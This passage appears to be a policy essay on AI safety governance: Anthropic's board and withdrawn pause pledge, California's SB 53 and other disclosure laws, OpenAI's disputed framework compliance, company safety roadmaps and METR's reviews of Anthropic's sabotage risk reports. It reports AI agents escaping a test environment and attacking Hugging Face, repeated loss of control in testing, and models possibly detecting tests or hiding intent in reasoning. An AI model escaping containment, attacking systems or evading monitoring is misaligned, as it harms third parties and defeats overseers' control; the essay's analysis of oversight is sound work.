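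Suppose, though, that the proposal reaches the board and that a simple majority decides. If the three directors whom the founders elected vote to drop the promise and the trust's four vote to keep it, the promise survives. If one of the trust's four changes sides, the board drops it. An empty seat could have the same effect. In early October one of the trust's seats was vacant, and under the rules that loops described at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided a three-to-three split.

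If the board drops the promise because one of the trust's directors changed sides, the trust can replace that director, although one of its four seats requires an additional approval. The new board could then restore the promise, but the company could train a model in the meantime.

Suppose an investment fund proposes a shareholder resolution to restore the promise. Even if every Class A share votes in favour, the founders can use their single share to outvote them by 50.1% to 49.9%. The public would decide only if the founders could not reach a majority among themselves, because their share would then be voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of Class A votes were in favour, the resolution would pass with 60% overall. But such resolutions are usually advisory in the United States, so the board could ignore the result.

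If the trust kept electing directors who insisted on the promise, the founders' remaining option would be to overrule it with the employees' help. Employees might refuse if they thought safety was at stake, but many also own shares. Anthropic has therefore made it hard to change who appoints the board, but the safety policy is still easy to drop.

OpenAI has a more explicit rule than Anthropic for halting a model's release. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. Ordinarily, though, OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after employees and investors revolted. Anthropic's trustees could meet similar resistance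 if they replaced directors over a safety dispute.

### The February change and the November delay

In February 2026, just over three months before it sent the SEC its first draft prospectus, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Nothing public shows that the coming listing influenced the decision, but withdrawing the pledge spared Anthropic from explaining to investors a promise that could have halted its main business. The version of the prospectus that Reuters saw was consistent with the change. According to The Straits Times, it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

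On 18 November, the day the registration took effect, a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to withdraw its pledge. They counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

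Those two camps presumably had different reasons for signing, so the number of signatures is better evidence of distrust than of agreement about what is wrong. The prospectus does support the accusation of racing, at least as Mowshowitz reads it. It is harder to tell from the filing whether Anthropic is less safe than its rivals.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research would continue.

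A reader of the prospectus would probably not have expected the delay. Anthropic had presented frequent releases as part of staying competitive. Mowshowitz, who read the filing more closely than most, concluded in October that the company would let outside evaluators in but would not slow down on its own. Its contracts also gave it a reason to keep large training runs on schedule. If the $70.7 billion falls due evenly over the year, Anthropic owes about $8 billion in any six weeks, whether or not it trains a new model. The delay does not cost the company that full amount, because it can use the same chips to serve customers.

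The prospectus did contain some hints that Anthropic might delay. The risk factor about capabilities outrunning safety measures describes roughly the problem that Amodei gave as the reason for the delay, and under the voting rules no outside shareholder could stop the founders from slowing down. A careful reader could therefore have seen that Anthropic might have a motive to delay and was free to do so, but not what would trigger a delay or when. Nothing public shows when the managers decided to delay, but if they were already planning it when they sold the shares, investors may ask why the prospectus did not mention it.

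The delay was also smaller than it sounds. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic may also have given up little by delaying, and it can end the delay as freely as it began it.

### Candour, understatement and promises

Mills calls the filing an "unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that its maker may find increasingly difficult to control. The best evidence of that candor is the incidents and the admission that commercial success could get in the way of safety. Anthropic gave potential customers and litigants specific facts that they could use against it.

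Mowshowitz thinks the opposite, that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He has the stronger case on the danger, since Amodei's own estimate of the odds is much starker than anything in the sentence about existential risk. The November delay supports him on the second point, because within five weeks of the filing Anthropic had made a sacrifice, if perhaps a small one, that the document gave investors little reason to expect. The delay also went against his conclusion that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but that may be because he based it on a text that, by his own account, understated what the company would do.

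A third criticism, which is plainly true, is that the warnings bind no one. The usual reply is that risk factors are not meant to contain promises. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that the rules require companies to outline their risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. By that standard Anthropic followed the rules, and a promise among the risk factors would have been out of place and a legal liability.

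But the reply covers only the 93 pages of risk factors. Anthropic had about 240 other pages to describe its business, governance and beliefs, and no rule prevented it from committing there to stop under stated conditions. Google's right to tie its funding to revenue targets shows that Anthropic will accept a precise condition when the other party has enough leverage to insist on one. The buyers of Class A shares had almost no leverage, and presumably few of them invested to slow the company down.

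## What California, New York, Illinois and the EU make developers file

Legislators can make Anthropic promise things about safety, which buyers of its shares could not. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from the largest developers for breaking their own safety policies. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, and the EU already receives reports from developers. Officials in California and the EU get some documents that the public cannot read, and these tend to be the closest to the developers' internal plans.

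### What California publishes and what it seals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for five kinds of document.

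| Document | When | Recipient | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review once a year, changes within 30 days | Everyone | The text, with redactions |
| Transparency report on a model | At or before release | Everyone | The text, with redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Every three months by default | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
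| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly totals |
| Employee's report of a danger or breach | Any time | Attorney General, among others | Anonymous yearly totals |

A developer's safety framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and what it then does, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, but the developer must follow its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. To drop a commitment, the developer only has to issue a new version of the framework and publish a justification.

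The legal duty to follow their own frameworks gives developers a reason to choose carefully which promises to include in them. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the July 2026 promise to delay development appears only in the scaling policy, the duty probably doesn't apply to it.

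A developer publishes the transparency report when it releases a new model, and can include it in the model's system card. The report summarises the risk assessments done under the developer's framework, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The developer does not have to publish one for a model it uses only internally.

The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) gets some information about that earlier period. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if they tell the office in writing, developers must send it a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". They submit it through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. The Act does not list what a summary must contain, though researchers have proposed contents. It also does not require developers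 to attach the assessment itself or give the office a specific power to demand it. The Act requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. This is stricter than the rule for a prospectus, where a company can simply leave information out. The Act has no redaction rule for the sealed summaries and hardly needs one, since a developer can leave anything out of a summary as long as the result isn't misleading.

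The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This presumably covers the sealed summaries too, since the wording is not limited to published statements. A developer is not liable for a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue under these provisions of SB 53, whereas buyers of shares can sue over a false prospectus themselves. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 15 minutes.

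### How the internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this change among those that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Others on the list include dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and adding the exception for statements made in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise reported that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

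The analysis gives no separate reason for sealing the assessments. It reprints a letter from three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups thought even confidential summaries went too far. They called the three-month interval unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries, so the requirement "could unintentionally make us less safe". They also objected to having to justify redactions and wanted a right to withhold trade secrets outright.

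California's constitution requires the legislature to give a reason whenever a law limits access to official records. In the Act, the legislature gave as its reason a finding that the reports might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and the finding does not mention trade secrets.

Safety is a good reason to keep parts of these documents secret, since an assessment that explained how a model had evaded the company's monitoring could help someone else do the same. It is a weaker reason to seal every summary in full, because the Act already lets developers redact published documents on these grounds. The business groups' own letter quotes the governor's expert working group as saying that developers can publish general details about risks "without undermining security", and that only specific vulnerabilities need careful handling.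 That seems to support publishing redacted summaries more than sealing them. A better argument for secrecy is that companies write more frankly when only officials will read their summaries, which may be true, but nobody outside the state government and the companies can check.

Like Apollo Research, the committee's staff thought the most serious risks might emerge well before a model's release, and they called the confidential summaries particularly important for that reason. Anthropic supported the bill and listed the summaries among the requirements it endorsed.

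### What the state may pass on

The California Public Records Act normally lets anyone request documents that a state agency holds. SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' reports and the internal-use summaries from the Act. The exemption covers whole documents, so a journalist can't use the Act to obtain even the harmless paragraphs of a summary. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own summaries.

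From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Both reports must contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information, and neither has to cover the internal-use summaries. The public may therefore never learn how many summaries companies send, or whether a company has stopped sending them. The Act also lets the two offices forward incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That provision does not mention the summaries, so legislators have no express right to read them.

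The first report on incidents may leave out the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Under the Act, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The committee's list of changes also included narrowing some categories to incidents that caused harm.

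Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to settle for such a narrow law, Pho reports. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This gives the state a way to learn what a summary left out. The law does not protect these employees if they go to a newspaper. The September 2025 changes removed protection for contractors, so outside testers are not covered.

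### New York's reports and Illinois's audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for the companies the act covers. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and issue a yearly report, according to the governor's December 2025 announcement. Developers can redact what they publish, and the state's attorney general can sue them for making false statements or failing to file required reports.

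The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed up to $10 million, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted when it compared the two states' bills. Both states cut their maximum by a factor of ten before their laws were final. New York's advantage over California is more likely to come from its specialised office than from its fines, because an agency with a register of developers will at least notice when one of them fails to file.

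*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law, SB 315, is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

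California dropped the idea of outside audits, which makes its law weaker. SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside a developer to check whether it follows its published framework. An auditor with access to internal assessments could find a broken promise and report it without revealing the details. But if auditors check a developer only against its own framework, a company that promised little will pass easily. The audits also start late, and developers such as Anthropic rewrite their policies so often that the frameworks the first auditors examine may not have been written yet.

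### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that decline to sign it, as Meta did, have to show in some other way that they meet the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Signatories send two documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

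The first is a safety framework, which the AI Office receives without redactions. In it, a signatory defines tiers of risk and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it comes close to revealing what the developer is building and by when. SB 53 does not require such a forecast.

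The second document is a model report, due by the time the signatory puts the model on the European market. In it, the signatory explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what would invalidate that judgement, and how it decided to go ahead. It also describes how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. A model report covers much more of what an internal plan would contain than a Californian transparency report does.

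The public sees far less, because signatories publish summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In practice, the developer first decides whether anyone else needs a summary.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, 3% is $900 million.

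The main weakness of the EU's system is timing. A company's detailed model report is due to the AI Office when the model reaches the market, and by then the company may have been using the model for its own research for months. California's summaries are meant to cover those months, but they are less detailed.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI in 2026 of violating its published safety framework and therefore SB 53.

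The first case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards against models at that level acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

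OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that the safeguards were necessary only if a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group.

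The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of how well models complete tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that he saw no ambiguity after reading the documents.

OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant, but an unclear rule does little to constrain a company that can settle its meaning in its own favour in the report that accompanies the release. Under SB 53, a developer changes its framework by publishing the new text with a justification. Whether OpenAI should have done this depends on whether its statement clarified the old rule or replaced it, and only a court could decide that authoritatively.

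The second allegation, made in September, depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to assign a risk tier from one to three for each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year.

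OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated the danger of loss of control, but according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for it.

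This seems to be the stronger allegation. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it apparently failed to follow its framework. If it did assign them, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessments and their results with each model. OpenAI could argue that the results in its system cards were a sufficient summary, but that is hard to defend for a risk that has no section in the cards.

No official has publicly ruled on either allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It opened one after the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without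 adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also considers OpenAI's claims about safety deceptive (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. No court has tested these claims yet. They resemble what the Midas Project had alleged, but the complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The older laws may have suited the state better, since SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and the attack had not met that law's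 threshold for an incident.

### Could the sealed summaries have settled the dispute?

The summaries could not have settled the February dispute in time. SB 53 took effect on 1 January, so on the default schedule the first ones were due around the end of March, weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex came out. A later summary might have helped with one of the two points in dispute. If OpenAI had assessed the risks of using the model internally, an honest summary would probably have described how long the model could work unsupervised and who was monitoring it. But OpenAI had already said publicly that its evidence on autonomy was indirect, and its summary would have relied on the same tests. The other point, what the framework's wording means, is a legal question that a risk assessment cannot settle.

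For the September allegation, the summaries could have shown whether OpenAI had skipped assessing loss of control, at least for internal use, or had done the assessment but failed to publish it. Readers of the system cards could already see that the tiers were missing.

The AI Office in Brussels may hold better evidence. OpenAI's May framework covers the same four dangers that every signatory to the EU's Code must assess, so OpenAI probably wrote it with both laws in mind. If OpenAI followed the Code, its model reports to the office should show how GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra compared with its risk tiers. Those reports may therefore contain the missing tiers, but the Midas Project cannot read them and, as far as anyone has said, neither can California.

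The lawsuit also casts doubt on how much the summaries help the people who enforce the law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If OpenAI had made any assessments of internal use, it should by then have sent the Office of Emergency Services two or three summaries on the default schedule. Perhaps the summaries contained little about these incidents, never reached the Attorney General's lawyers, or were too general to build a case on.

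### Federal bills that would replace the state laws

Congress could end much of this required filing. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident reporting system in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains that the override applies to laws on AI development, which would presumably include SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Tech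 Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

A more ambitious Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft had become law by early December.

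Officials might well learn more under the House draft, because an audit every six months should reveal more than summaries that the companies write about themselves. But the public could lose the published frameworks that the Midas Project relied on, unless Congress required developers to keep publishing them.

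## Safety plans that developers publish themselves, and outsiders who read the full versions

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but it does not require a schedule of the safety work the company hopes to finish next year. Anthropic publishes one voluntarily. OpenAI has published dates for automating its own research, and Google DeepMind has set out how it would argue that a powerful model is safe. Outsiders can check these plans later only if they include dates and something to measure. Most outsiders see only what the company chose to publish, but a few reviewers, chiefly METR, have read the full versions of some of Anthropic's documents.

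### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic (2026) keeps its Frontier Safety Roadmap on a web page with a log of changes. Its goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. A second page, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), preserves the original wording of goals that the company has met, changed or dropped. By late October, Anthropic had closed five of the goals it set in February.

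| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April; Anthropic later moved one of their deadlines from May to September |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no further goal followed |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted this as met on 8 July |
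| Match or beat the bug bounty at finding ways round safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |

Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic published policy proposals, but they have to take its word that it wrote a report on data retention, because the report is internal. Anthropic had promised to follow that report with either a new goal or an announcement that it would not set one. It made the announcement, which fulfilled the promise but gave readers very little information.

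The goal about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, fared worst. Anthropic had said it would compare a sample of its training data with the constitution and thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are aligned. It later wrote in its own log that it had run the comparison but stopped doing so routinely, because its existing reviews were already catching everything the comparison found. It also wrote that it had tested its arguments "not as extensively as we had intended", and that it had retired the goal 18 days after the target date. Anthropic still promises to keep the public constitution up to date, but alignment is now the only one of the four areas without a dated goal.

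Two of Anthropic's current goals are due on 1 January 2027. One is to keep central records of all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models, and the other is to automate investigations of misuse. A third goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, and Anthropic itself will have to count how many it has completed.

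Anthropic thinks it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the security improvements is months later, so its systems could reach that level before the improvements are finished.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic designed the new policy for flexibility and that the roadmap's items are only public goals. GovAI was more favorable, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. The log gives some support to GovAI, since a company under a strict promise might have declared the constitution goal met, whereas Anthropic admitted that it fell short. But the log also supports Mowshowitz, because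 Anthropic could retire the goal without penalty.

Anthropic also regularly publishes risk reports under the 2026 policy. AI for Less Suffering (2026) quotes the policy's announcement, which promised a report every three to six months, with some redactions. Anthropic has kept to that schedule, publishing the first report in February and the second, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August.

A blog post on the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights what changed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons after finding a safeguard lapse that it had missed for eleven months. Readers can compare such ratings between reports but can't easily test them, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with both "low" and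 "very low".

### OpenAI's target dates and Google DeepMind's research plan

OpenAI's clearest public targets concern how much research its AI will do. In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built the intern. It defines an intern as a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced human a few days.

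OpenAI set that target, wrote the definition and judged the result. Its second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gives a measure that makes progress easier to check. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. This is consistent with the September announcement, since an intern can ask for help, but it shows how imprecise the term "intern" is, and "legitimate AI researcher" is even less precise. If OpenAI keeps publishing the same percentage, readers in March 2028 will be able to judge progress better than they could from the label alone.

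The posts also contain spending figures, which can reveal more than a company intends. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents by mid-August, and $2,400 a day at list prices by October. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that OpenAI's chart of this spending climbed steeply from late July. His best guess is that staff had just got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the chart shows that staff began using the model about a month or more before its September release, which no state law would have required OpenAI to tell the public.

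The September post is frank about safety but has no timetable for it. Fortune quotes OpenAI's admission that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has a target date for an automated researcher, which would speed up recursive self-improvement, but does not yet know how to make that process safe.

Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), is a long technical paper by the company's safety team on preventing severe harm from AI that performs roughly at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, summarises it. The paper names four sources of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural problems in society) and focuses on the first two. It proposes that the company base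 its decisions to deploy a model on a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the model is unable to do something dangerous, or that the company would catch it if it tried.

The institute's summary of the paper gives no deadlines. Someone could later ask whether Google made a safety case for a particular model and whether the case was any good, but nobody could say that it was late.

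### How the Future of Life Institute graded the strategies

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers what a company is doing to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute's staff gathered model cards, research papers, published policies and other public material up to 3 June, and sent the companies a survey. Five answered, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

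Existential safety was the industry's weakest area. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+.

The panel wanted several things that it could not find:

- Numbers. The institute urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones. For its previous edition, in December 2025, it had searched for a plan that put a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of an AI, and found none at any of the eight companies it then covered.
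- A named decision-maker. It remained unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At OpenAI, the leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group.
- Assessment before internal use. The institute asked OpenAI to assess the risks before its staff use a model widely, instead of afterwards.

It also criticised four companies for weakening their pledges to pause. The panel called the companies' constructive efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

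The panel may grade more harshly than another would. It includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have long warned about advanced AI, and the president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see whether one severe marker pulled an average down. Because of the cut-off, the grades also don't reflect Anthropic's second risk report or OpenAI's research posts.

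A more basic limit is that the grades were based mostly on public evidence. An F may mean that a company has no plan, or that it has one but neither published it nor answered the survey. A company that does poor safety work could also get a better grade by describing that work well. Only someone who can read the internal version and question the people who wrote it could tell these cases apart.

### How METR reviewed an unredacted report

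METR has read the full versions of Anthropic's safety reports several times. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The report assesses the risk that the model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes what happened next.

On 11 February Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft under a nondisclosure agreement. The team also received a draft of an internal Anthropic review. It could ask employees questions in a shared Slack channel or in comments on the document. It requested clarification or more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several rounds.

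METR's team then judged the redactions. It asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were true, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether anything removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had made five redactions and attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought these labels were broadly accurate, though it would have added "operational security" to the public safety one. It believed that publishing all five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

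METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the report in response by 3 March. METR then updated its review and submitted both versions to Anthropic for clearance. Anthropic could demand redactions, and METR could say publicly if Anthropic had done so. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, a power METR wants to end. The review came out on 12 March, after customers had been using the model for weeks.

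### What the questions changed

Anthropic revised the sabotage risk report in response to METR's comments, and METR then dropped two criticisms it had classed as significant and six it had classed as minor. A correction during the first such review, in 2025, was more important. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the subject of that review, was written as practice for future obligations, and METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its models.

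One of METR's questions to Anthropic concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers can watch this text for signs of bad intentions, but it becomes less reliable if training has rewarded the model for making it look harmless. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. It may well have believed this, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reader of the public report could not have known to ask for those details. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

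METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what individual employees believed. Anthropic invited staff to volunteer and let METR contact them and others privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

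### Where METR disagreed

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in 2025 and again in March 2026, when it accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the reasoning, because it thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

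That second criticism grew into a separate dispute over Anthropic's first company-wide risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none thought it could.

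METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how weak that evidence was. The most sceptical answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the odds at 40% would have counted as reassuring. Five of the 16 at first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. Four changed their answers. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

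METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

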